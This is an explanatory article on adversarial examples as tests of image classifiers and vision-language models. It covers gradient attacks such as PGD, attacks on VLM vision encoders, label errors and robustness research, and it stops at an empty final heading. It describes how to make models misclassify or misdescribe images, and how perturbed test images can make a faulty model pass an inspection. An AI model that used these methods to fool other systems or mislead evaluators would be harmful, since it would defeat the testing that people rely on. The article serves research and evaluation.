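# Adversarial examples as tests of vision models, and the labels those tests depend on

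## What adversarial examples are and why researchers use them to test vision models

An adversarial example is an input made or chosen so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong while people still get it right. In a typical case, a model classifies a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, although the photograph looks ordinary to people. Researchers have studied such images intensively since 2013, partly because an attacker might use them and partly because they are useful as tests, since an image that a model misclassifies can reveal what the model relies on. These tests need correct labels to compare the model's answers against, and the people and procedures that produce the labels also make mistakes.

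### What a model takes in and how researchers score it

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. It receives the picture as numbers. A digital colour image stores a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, usually on a scale of 256 steps. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, define a classifier as a function *f* from *m* pixel values to one of *k* classes. Most classifiers compute a score for each class and return the class with the highest score. Papers usually report that score as the model's confidence, after scaling all the scores to sum to one. Developers train the classifier by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels on a large set of example images, rather than writing the rules that lead from pixels to scores themselves.

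Much of this research uses ImageNet-1k, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes that include dog breeds, tools and vehicles. Its validation set, which researchers keep out of training and use for testing, has 50,000 images. Each has a reference label, the answer that the test set counts as correct. To score a classifier, a researcher runs it on every image and counts how often its output matches the reference label, so a classifier that matches 45,000 of the 50,000 has an accuracy of 90%. This count compares the two labels without checking either against the picture. The reference labels also did not always start from a careful look at the picture. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole validation set and report in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that the search query that retrieved a photograph typically determined its original label.

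A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and answers in text. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) lists captioning and answering questions about a picture among the common uses. A VLM usually combines a language model with a vision encoder, a network that turns the picture into numbers the language model can process alongside the words. Its answers are harder to score automatically than a classifier's, since "sofa" and "grey couch" may both be right. Test builders can ask yes-or-no questions, compare the text with answers collected from people, or use the VLM as an ImageNet classifier, as in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026). When a VLM says an object is in an image and it is not, the error is called object hallucination.

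### Three kinds of adversarial example

The term "adversarial example" has no settled definition. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) defines adversarial examples as inputs "that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". For testing, how the model compares with people matters more than whether an attacker designed the input. If people cannot tell what a picture shows either, researchers learn little about the model from its wrong answer.

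The oldest kind of adversarial example is an ordinary image with a perturbation, a change to its pixel values meant to make the model fail. A norm bound, written ε, limits the size of the change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal condition: the distance between the original image *x* and the altered image *x′* is at most ε, and the model misclassifies *x′*. Under the most common measure of distance, no pixel value may change by more than ε. The panda example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). A classifier called GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%. The bound was 0.007, about one step on the 256-step scale of pixel values, and a person sees no difference between the two images. *Convolutional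 neural networks*, a radiology overview, reprints the picture with the same confidence figures. Researchers summarise such tests as robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after an attack within a stated norm bound.

An unrestricted adversarial example has no limit on how much its pixels can change, so its maker has to preserve the meaning of the image in some other way. The simplest way is to change only the colours. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes splitting an image into hue, saturation and brightness, then shifting the hue and saturation of all pixels by the same amounts while leaving the brightness alone. Brightness carries the outlines and shading, so a green frog might become a purple frog of exactly the same shape, even though nearly every pixel value may have changed, some by a lot. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic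 Manipulation* (2019) presents a more selective method, which recolours an image with a colourisation model. The colours that fool the classifier are often clearly related to its wrong answer. For example, adding green pushes it towards "golf cart", presumably because most photographs of golf carts contain a lot of grass.

Natural adversarial examples are unaltered photographs that people can classify but models misclassify. The only adversarial step is choosing the photographs. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) shows several photographs of an American alligator swimming, for which a classifier's answers included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

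These kinds of adversarial examples get their reference labels in different ways. An image altered by a small enough perturbation keeps the label of the original, because a change that nobody can see should not turn a panda into something else. If an image has been recoloured, the original label may no longer fit, as with a lemon turned orange. A photograph newly collected from the web has no label that a tester can trust until somebody checks it.

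### From small perturbations to any image at all

Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in 2013 while studying the common assumption that a network that classifies an image correctly will also classify nearly identical images correctly. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network return a chosen wrong label, and found one for every image they tried on every network they studied. In one set of examples, AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier, labelled every altered picture "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 intensity levels a pixel can take.

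The effect depended on how the changes were chosen, not only on their size. In a test on handwritten digits, 51% were still classified correctly after random noise made them hardly readable, but none were after deliberately chosen changes with about a sixteenth of the noise's spread. Many of the images altered to fool one network also fooled networks with a different number of layers, or networks trained on an entirely separate set of images. This tendency to fool other models, called transfer, makes it unlikely that the failures are a quirk of one network.

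A year later Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation based on simple arithmetic. In a model that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, adding a perturbation η to the image *x* changes the total by **w**·η, the sum of each weight times the change at its pixel. If every pixel value changes by ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the total grows by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight and *n* the number of pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so with ε at 0.007 and an average weight size of 0.01, the total grows by about 10. If the signs of the changes were random, most contributions would cancel and the total would typically move by about 0.03. Deep networks are not linear, but the group argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen, and a fast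 attack built on that idea worked on a range of them. The attack's success supports the explanation but doesn't prove that it is complete, and theorists still work on the question, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

The widening began in 2018 with *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. In it, Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the norm bound had started as a toy problem, attractive because changed images automatically keep their original labels and evaluation is easy. Researchers had hoped that solutions would generalise to other kinds of change, but these mostly did not. The group reduced the accuracy of the strongest known defence for handwritten digits to zero by changing only unimportant background pixels, with no limit on the size of the changes.

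Later that year, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which a model had to tell birds from bicycles or abstain, and an attacker could submit any picture. Because the picture might not be close to any labeled picture, human judges had to decide what it showed, and an attack counted only if they were unanimous. In 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues presented adversarial examples that were unaltered photographs.

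Vision-language models (VLMs) are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik and Naseer, 2026) traces this weakness to the vision encoder, through which a perturbed image reaches the language model, and reports near-zero performance under attack for models without special protection.

### Attack and diagnosis

Whether an attacker can succeed against a particular system depends on what the attacker wants, knows and can do, which security researchers call a threat model. Small perturbations look less dangerous when judged this way. Gilmer and colleagues examined the scenarios that papers had offered as motivation and found no real case in which an attacker needed a change that people could not see. Someone who wants to defeat a traffic camera can put a clear, reflective spray on the licence plate. Someone who illegally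 streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the video or film a television screen, and viewers will put up with it. An attacker who is free to submit any picture might not have to alter one, and can try ordinary photographs until the model misclassifies one.

Researchers can use adversarial examples to learn about a model from its failures, even if no one would ever mount the attack. The 2013 work had no security motive. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose worst-case behaviour is worth studying even if no one would try to make it crash. Carlini and colleagues also want to study the gap between people and machines, since a classifier may outperform people on ordinary images but do no better than guessing on altered images that people recognise easily.

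An attacker needs only one success and doesn't have to understand it, but diagnosing a model's weaknesses requires a pattern across many failures. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that classifiers tended to predict "hummingbird" for hummingbird feeders and "shovel" for snow, and suggested that the models had associated objects with their usual surroundings. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on looking through tens of thousands of candidate images, not on an experiment that removes the feeder or the snow and checks whether the prediction changes.

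Ordinary test accuracy would not have revealed most of these failures, in part because some are too rare. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, whereas a search aimed at failures may find one quickly. Other failures are common in the world but scarce in the test set, because the test photographs resemble the training photographs. ImageNet's photographs tend to be clear close-ups, and a model that recognises cows by the green pasture will do well as long as the test cows stand on grass. Standard classifiers usually score 90% or more on ordinary ImageNet images from 200 selected classes, but one of them scored about 2% on the natural adversarial examples that Hendrycks and colleagues collected for the same classes. The 2% score shows that ordinary test accuracy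 can miss many failures, but it does not estimate how often the classifier fails in daily use, because the collectors kept only pictures that similar models had already got wrong.

People can also search for such examples by hand. For *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), each student in a graduate course proposed five questions that seemed easy for people but that leading models from around October 2025 failed. The students produced about 287 questions. The benchmark's builders then had to check that every question was well defined, reword some, and correct the reference answers.

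### Three readings of a recorded failure

Reference labels need checking because a test records a failure whenever the model's output differs from the label, whatever the cause. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), a review of ImageNet mistakes, opens with a photograph of an unbaked bagel. The reference label is "dough", so the test counted the classifier's answer of "bagel" as an error.

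Suppose a reviewer holds that dough is not a bagel until it is baked. Then the label "dough" is correct, the classifier's answer of "bagel" is wrong, and the case is evidence about the classifier, perhaps that it responds to the ring shape and ignores the pale surface. A colleague might object that dough shaped into a bagel is already a bagel. On that view the case is a label error, meaning that the reference label does not fit the image. Correcting the label turns the failure into a success and removes the evidence about shape and surface. Someone else might find nothing in the class definitions about when dough becomes a bagel and conclude that the image is ambiguous, meaning that careful people cannot settle on one answer under the definitions they have. The test should then accept both answers or drop the image. Vasudevan and colleagues wrote that many of the remaining mistakes were reasonable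 enough that they probably should not count.

Some other pictures are easier to judge. In another photograph labelled "dough", the classifier predicted "jigsaw puzzle". The pieces look a little like jigsaw pieces, but the reviewers called this a major mistake. Where the label was "bee" and the classifier predicted "fly", the insect was a bee-fly, which is a fly, so the label was wrong. Volkov and colleagues found a suspension bridge labelled "pier". They also show a photograph labelled "computer mouse" that contains a desk, a keyboard and a mobile phone. A classifier that predicts "desk" is marked wrong, although the desk is in plain view. The label is correct, but allowing only one label per picture forces an arbitrary choice among several right answers, so this image is ambiguous too.

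Faulty or unclear labels are common enough to change results. Vasudevan and colleagues report that five reviewers went through all 676 apparent mistakes of one strong classifier and struck 298 (44%) because the answer was right or unclear or the reference label was faulty. Deliberately searching for failures makes the problem worse, because a wrong label makes good models appear to fail just as reliably as a hard picture does. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used new labels from Volkov and colleagues to check the ImageNet validation images that 66 classifiers all got wrong. The original label was wrong for 61% of these images, compared with 11.1% of the whole validation set.

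## Perturbing images to expose a model's weaknesses

A slightly perturbed image keeps its original label, so the tester does not need an annotator. Finding a change that makes the model fail is harder, because most small changes have hardly any effect.

### Setting up the test

The tester first chooses a model. The attacks described below use the model's weights to compute how each pixel value affects the output. A tester without the weights can attack a similar model instead, and the resulting images may also fool the chosen model.

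The norm bound ε limits the size of the perturbation. Many studies use CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Researchers using it most often let each pixel value change by up to 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale. Others limit the L2 norm, the straight-line length of the whole perturbation, which permits a large change to a few pixels if the rest hardly change.

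The choice of ε strongly affects the result. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked two networks of the same design, ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10. One had ordinary training. The other had adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training images during training and teaches the network to classify the attacked copies correctly. The table gives the share of test images that each network still classified correctly.

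| Training | Unaltered images | ε = 3/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% | 14.2% |

Adversarial training lowered the network's accuracy on unaltered images by about six percentage points. It greatly improved accuracy on perturbed images at ε = 3/255, but most of that benefit was gone at 16/255. A robust accuracy figure therefore means little unless the tester also states ε.

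The tester also decides what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong label, such as "ship" for a cat. Targeted attacks are harder, but they show whether an attacker could control which mistake the model makes.

### One step, then many

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model's output fits the label. The standard attacks keep the weights fixed and adjust the image's pixels to raise the loss. To choose these adjustments, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases.

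The gradient-sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here *x* is the image, *y* its label, *f* the model and *L* the loss. The sign function keeps only whether each number in the gradient is positive or negative, so every pixel value moves up or down by exactly ε. For a targeted attack, the tester replaces *y* with the desired wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

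Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain how many small changes can add up to an adversarial example. Suppose the model has 150,528 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and that a positive total means "cat". Changing every input by ε = 4/255 against the sign of its weight lowers the total by 150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255, or about 23.6. Changing every input by the same amount in a random direction shifts the total by zero on average, with a standard deviation of √150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255, or about 0.06.

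The aligned change is therefore about 388 times as effective as a typical random change of the same size, a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs. Suppose the total for a cat photograph is 5. The attack can reduce it to zero with an ε of about 0.85/255, less than one step on the pixel scale. For a random change to produce a typical shift of 5, it would have to alter every pixel value by about 1.29, more than the full range from black to white.

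Deep networks are not linear, so the gradient at the original image is a reliable guide only close to that image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

1. Add a random perturbation within the norm bound to the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
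4. If any value now differs from the original by more than ε, pull it back to the limit. This is the projection. Keep all values within the valid pixel range as well.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then check the model's answer.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write one round as

δₜ = proj(δₜ₋₁ + α · sign(∇L(f(x + δₜ₋₁), y)))

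where δ is the perturbation. They use ten rounds with α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255 during adversarial training. A pixel value can travel 20/255 in total under these settings, so it has room to change direction along the way and still reach the limit.

### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

A model classifies an image robustly if no perturbation within the bound changes its correct answer. Nobody can try every perturbation, so testers run an attack and count the images on which it fails. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed. A high score can therefore come from a weak attack as well as from a robust model.

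The problem is especially serious when someone adds a defence and tests it on old attack images. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits scored 98.63% on clean images and 32.47% under PGD with ε = 0.15. Rounding the pixel values to fewer levels before classification raised the score on the attacked images to 46.56%. But PGD had produced those images for the undefended classifier, and an attack that took the rounding into account might well have lowered the score again.

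The usual safeguard is AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, including modified versions of PGD, designed to work without tuning. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four fail. AutoAttack can be only slightly stronger than a well-run PGD attack. Bartoldson and colleagues note that their 40-step PGD gives accuracies about 1% higher than AutoAttack and takes much less computation. AutoAttack's main benefit is that different groups can compare their results. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

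In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues set a RobustBench record of 74% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, about three points above the previous best. For a March 2026 study, Salvatore and colleagues took CIFAR-10 networks from the leaderboard, none of them from after 2024. This is only weak evidence that the record still stands, because they were not trying to list the latest entries.

The 74% is low by ordinary standards, since the best models get almost all unaltered CIFAR-10 images right. It also took a lot of computation, because the record model trained on 300 million synthetic images and a ten-step attack makes each round of training take about nine times as much computing. From a series of smaller models, Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much computing power developers used. They estimated that people would also get about 90% of the attacked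 images right, because some of the images no longer fit their labels.

### What the perturbations contain

A successful perturbation shows that the model's correct answer depended on details too faint for people to notice. The smallest ε that works also roughly indicates how close the image is to being misclassified. But the perturbation usually looks like noise, so it does not show which details mattered, or whether they were related to the objects the model is meant to recognize.

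Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that adversarial perturbations that look like noise contain real information about the classes. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. For two classes labeled +1 and −1, a feature *f* is useful if *y*·*f*(*x*) is above zero on average, where *y* is the label of image *x*. A useful feature is non-robust if that average drops below zero when an attacker picks the worst perturbation for each image. Training only for accuracy does not favor fur or ears over a faint pattern that predicts the class just as well.

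To test this, the group trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 and used it to rebuild the training set. For each image, they picked a new class, ran a targeted PGD attack towards it with 100 steps and a perturbation of L2 norm at most 0.5, and relabelled the image as that class. To a person, the new images look like normal photographs with nearly all the labels wrong. The group then trained a fresh classifier on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their original labels.

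When the researchers picked the new classes at random, the fresh classifier got 63.3% of the test photographs right, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. On ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad categories, the same procedure gave 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

A stricter version gave each image the label of the next class on the list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every bird "cat". If the fresh classifier had learned from what people see, it would have labelled normal cats "deer". It gave such shifted labels to 16.2% of the test photographs, but correct labels to 43.7%. Apparently, it had learned features that help identify real cats from the perturbations on the bird pictures.

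The group repeated the experiment with perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network, which should rely much less on faint patterns. This time the fresh classifier gave the correct label for only 5.8% of the photographs and the shifted label for 65.5%. This supports the idea that the useful signal came from non-robust features rather than a side effect of relabelling.

They also tried to remove the faint patterns by rebuilding the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way classified 85.4% of unaltered test photographs correctly, and 21.85% of attacked ones at an L2 bound of 0.5. A network trained in the ordinary way on the original images classified none of the attacked ones correctly. The training images, as well as the training method, can therefore make a model vulnerable.

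The explanation also fits transfer. Two models trained on similar photographs will probably learn similar faint patterns, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class images. Adversarial examples from the original network more often fooled the designs that had learned more from these images.

### Objections and replications

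The online journal Distill published several replies in August 2019. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the attack had also added weak traces of visible features. Goh trained a linear model on the random-label images, using only ten features that small perturbations could not reverse, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on normal photographs. Part of the 63.3% may therefore come from visible features. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which appears to be the ImageNet figure.) When trained on the next-class images, the linear model scored 6.81%, worse than guessing, so this objection does not apply to the stricter experiment.

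*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a model can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. Wallace trained a network briefly, collected the 18,768 training images it misclassified, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on those images reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set. In Wallace's interpretation, the labels leak information about the model that produced them, and the perturbations are unnecessary. Ilyas and colleagues replied that this is their own explanation in another form. If a half-trained model calls a horse on grass a "frog", for instance, a new model can learn from that label that green backgrounds go with frogs, which is often true.

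Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, raised the main objection by building adversarial examples with no useful content. Nakkiran changed the PGD step to push the attacked network towards the wrong class while keeping ten similar networks on the right one. The resulting images fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network 0.8% of the time (normal PGD images fooled the new network 52.1% of the time). When Nakkiran repeated the next-class experiment with the new images, the classifier trained on them got 2.5% of normal photographs right. So some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network and contain nothing that another model can learn from.

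Nakkiran's article also reports a result less favorable to Ilyas and colleagues. In a rerun of their experiment with normal PGD and a bound of 8/255 per pixel value, the fresh classifier gave the correct label for 23.7% of normal photographs and the shifted label for 40.4%. It still learned from the perturbations, but more from what people see. How heavily a model relies on the faint patterns seems to depend on the attack and its settings.

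Another of Nakkiran's examples shows that wrong labels in the training data can make a model fragile. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can solve it and withstand changes of up to 0.9 on a scale where black and white are two units apart. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 such images until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust classifier, so the fragility came from memorising the label errors.

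Ilyas and colleagues agreed that such "bugs" exist. They replied that they had never attributed all adversarial examples to useful features, and that fixing the bugs would not remove the examples that those features cause.

Crawford and colleagues measured how common each kind is. They first repeated the training experiments and got similar accuracies, 62.0% for random labels and 33.4% for next-class labels. Then they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and checked how much each adversarial image changed the copies' outputs. If the outputs hardly changed, the image exploited a quirk of the attacked network. By their loosest cut-off, 64.3% of successful attacks on the ordinary network exploited such quirks at ε = 1/255, but only 14.5% did at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Very small perturbations therefore mostly reveal accidents of one training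 run, while larger ones reveal patterns that other copies of the network also rely on.

A tester can roughly gauge the difference by flipping, cropping or slightly recolouring the attacked image. In one test, these changes restored the correct answer about 86% of the time for images deliberately made not to transfer, compared with about 5% for normal PGD images.

### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

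Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that a network can represent more features than it has neurons, as long as only a few are active at once. This is called superposition. The features have to overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. The overlap does little harm in normal images, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features a little, and the small effects add up as they do in the linear example.

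The evidence linking superposition to adversarial vulnerability is strongest in toy models, where researchers can measure and control it. Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to represent 100 features with 20 neurons. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. In a ResNet-18, a real image classifier, they found only indirect signs that adversarial training had reduced superposition, and they could not change superposition directly to test its effect on robustness.

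Superposition and the account of Ilyas and colleagues can both be true. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) links them through adversarial training, which makes a network drop its non-robust features and so leaves fewer features to pack. On artificial data where the researchers had chosen which features were robust, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but that networks can be vulnerable without it.

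Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. For each class, they consider all possible images that a network assigns to it with more than 90% confidence and estimate in how many independent directions those images vary. Real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class vary in about 10 or 20 directions, depending on the method. The images that an ordinary network confidently assigns to the same class vary in about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. The network's "cat" region therefore extends through nearly all of image space. It consists mostly of images that look like noise to people, but part of it lies close to every photograph of a dog.

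If this is right, more robust networks should have smaller class regions. Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern in the 18 networks they checked, although the regions of even the most robust networks still had about 250 dimensions by one measure. This is a correlation, and adversarial training could shrink the regions and improve robustness without one causing the other. The result also doesn't show which patterns put a picture inside a region, which a tester needs to know to diagnose a model.

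### Perturbing what a VLM's vision encoder produces

The same attacks work on models that combine images with text. CLIP, a widely used example, has an image encoder and a text encoder that turn their inputs into lists of numbers called embeddings. To classify a picture, a researcher compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest. The similarities serve as class scores, so an attack can work by raising the loss on them. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) ran PGD and AutoAttack on CLIP-style models this way in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*.

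A VLM that answers in sentences has no fixed list of classes, so the tester needs a different goal. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* describes an attack on the vision encoder alone. In the targeted version, the attacker changes an image until its embedding is close, in mean squared difference, to that of a second image. In the untargeted version, the attacker moves the embedding as far as possible from its original value. The gradient of the difference is zero at the original image and gives no direction to move in, so the attack starts by adding a tiny amount of random noise.

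The attack takes little compute because it never has to run the language model. The encoder holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four open models studied. The researchers used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and asked each VLM for a one-sentence description. Another language model then judged whether the description's meaning had changed or, in the targeted case, whether it matched the second picture.

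| Model | Untargeted success, ε = 0.05 | Targeted success, ε = 0.05 | Targeted success, ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% | 29.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

The attacks almost always destroyed the description, but their success at replacing it with a chosen one varied widely. The target pictures were random, so a typical task was to make the model describe a dog in a meadow as something like a bedside lamp. In one successful case, the model described a tank as "an ambulance", an object hallucination that the attacker caused on purpose.

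These bounds are large. An ε of 0.05 is about 13/255, well above the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and 0.20 is 51/255, a fifth of the pixel range. The untargeted figures also depend on the judge, since a judge that mistakes a rewording for a change of meaning would count a failed attack as a success. The four VLMs have only about 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the results do not directly apply to the largest commercial models. However, a larger language model may not help much if it receives the same faulty embedding, and the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen uses the same vision encoder as the small one tested here.

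The geometric explanation seems to apply to vision encoders too. Salvatore and colleagues searched for images that CLIP matched strongly to a given phrase and found that these images varied in more than 135,000 of the 150,528 possible directions. The estimate was about the same for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a string of random letters.

### How ordinary damage differs from an attack

Most images a model processes in use have not been altered by an attacker, but many are blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. Researchers test how well a model handles such images by applying a fixed list of these changes, called corruptions, at several strengths and averaging the results. ImageNet-C, an early test set of this kind, showed that a model with high accuracy on clean photographs can still perform poorly under common corruptions.

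A corruption test measures average performance, whereas an attack searches for the worst case. In the linear example, random noise typically moved the total by 0.06 and an attack of the same size moved it by 23.6, so a model can pass a noise test and still fail under almost every attack. A model can also withstand attacks but fail on corrupted images. Heavy blur changes many pixel values by much more than 8/255, so high robust accuracy at that bound does not guarantee accuracy on blurred photographs.

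Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 VLMs on multiple-choice questions about images, using 19 types of corruption at five strengths. They found that mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy. This is possible because changing a wrong answer can raise the score but cannot lower it. To investigate the gains, they also compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the answer options before and after corruption.

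Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.90 on the clean picture and 0.45 on a blurred copy, with every other option lower still. Its accuracy is unchanged, but it is now close to making a mistake. Sui and colleagues found many such losses that accuracy did not reveal, as well as cases where the model became more confident in a wrong answer. Some of the accuracy gains came with broader losses on questions the model had originally answered correctly.

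These effects are larger than they would be on a random set of questions, so their size does not carry over to everyday use. From a pool of 4,000 questions, the group kept 849 on which corruption tended to change the answers of three small VLMs. This selection makes the test sensitive to differences between models.

### Perturbations that hide mistakes

A perturbation can also make a bad model look good. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, call an image hypocritical if the model originally misclassifies it but a small perturbation makes the model classify it correctly. The attacker uses PGD to lower the loss on the correct label instead of raising it.

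Tao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, so it learned nothing useful and scored 9.8% on the normal test set. After they perturbed the test images by at most 8/255, it scored 100%. A properly trained network went from 94.4% to 100%, so the perturbed test no longer separated the two networks. Even an untrained network rose from 8.5% to 82.6%.

Someone who wanted a faulty model to pass an inspection could use this trick on the test images, for example by planting altered pictures on websites where testers collect data. Checking the labels would not reveal this, because the labels would be correct and the pictures would look normal. Tao and colleagues found that adversarial training reduces the effect but does not remove it, so testers also need to control where their images come from and who can change them before the test.

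## Checking that a changed image still deserves its label

A tester who perturbs a photograph of a horse usually keeps scoring the model against the label "horse". This avoids having to ask people to label the altered picture, but it relies on the picture still showing a horse. A perturbed image that no longer matches its reference label is an invalid adversarial image.

### How an inherited label goes wrong

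A perturbation can change which class an image shows. In one example from Bartoldson and colleagues, a ten-step attack made a CIFAR-10 horse look like something between a horse and a dog. After the stronger AutoAttack, people no longer called it a horse. Both attacks stayed within the usual bound of 8/255.

A perturbation can also cover or replace the object. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, with a change of L2 norm 19. Random noise of the same norm is invisible when spread over the whole picture. The L2 norm allows large changes to a few pixels, so in any dataset with small objects, even a modest bound allows a perturbation to hide some of them.

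Sometimes the original label names only one of several objects in the image. An ImageNet photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a desk, so an attack that changes the model's answer from "computer mouse" to "desk" counts as a success even though both answers are correct.

An outdated label can distort the score in either direction. Suppose an image labeled "horse" has been changed so that it now looks like a dog. The test marks "dog" as wrong, although most people would give that answer, and marks "horse" as right, although a model that answers "horse" has missed a visible change.

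### Judging the images that fooled a record model

The most direct evidence on CIFAR-10 comes from Bartoldson and colleagues. Their record-setting 2024 network classified 7,371 of the 10,000 test images correctly under AutoAttack, a robust accuracy of 73.71%. They then checked whether the other 2,629 attacked images still showed what their labels said.

Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, sorted each attacked image into one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people also classified the originals. On average, they labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. The people's average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%.

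Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one judge gave it with high confidence. This rule makes it less likely that an image counts as valid through a lucky guess, since someone guessing among ten classes will be right about one time in ten. By this standard, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

For 39% of the invalid images, the network and a majority of the people gave the same wrong answer. The group called these images deceptive because they clearly showed an object of the wrong class. The perturbations had added features of birds, deer or dogs to the originals. The remaining invalid images showed no clear object.

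| | All 10,000 images | The 9,273 valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Record network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Removing the invalid images doesn't change the network's 7,371 correct answers, so its score becomes 7,371/9,273. The group assumed that people would get all 7,371 of those images right, and added the average number that people got right among the rest. Both scores rise by about six points, and the network stays about 17 points behind people. Nobody should therefore expect a score of 100% on this test, but the invalid images don't explain why the network does worse than people.

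### How much weight the panel can bear

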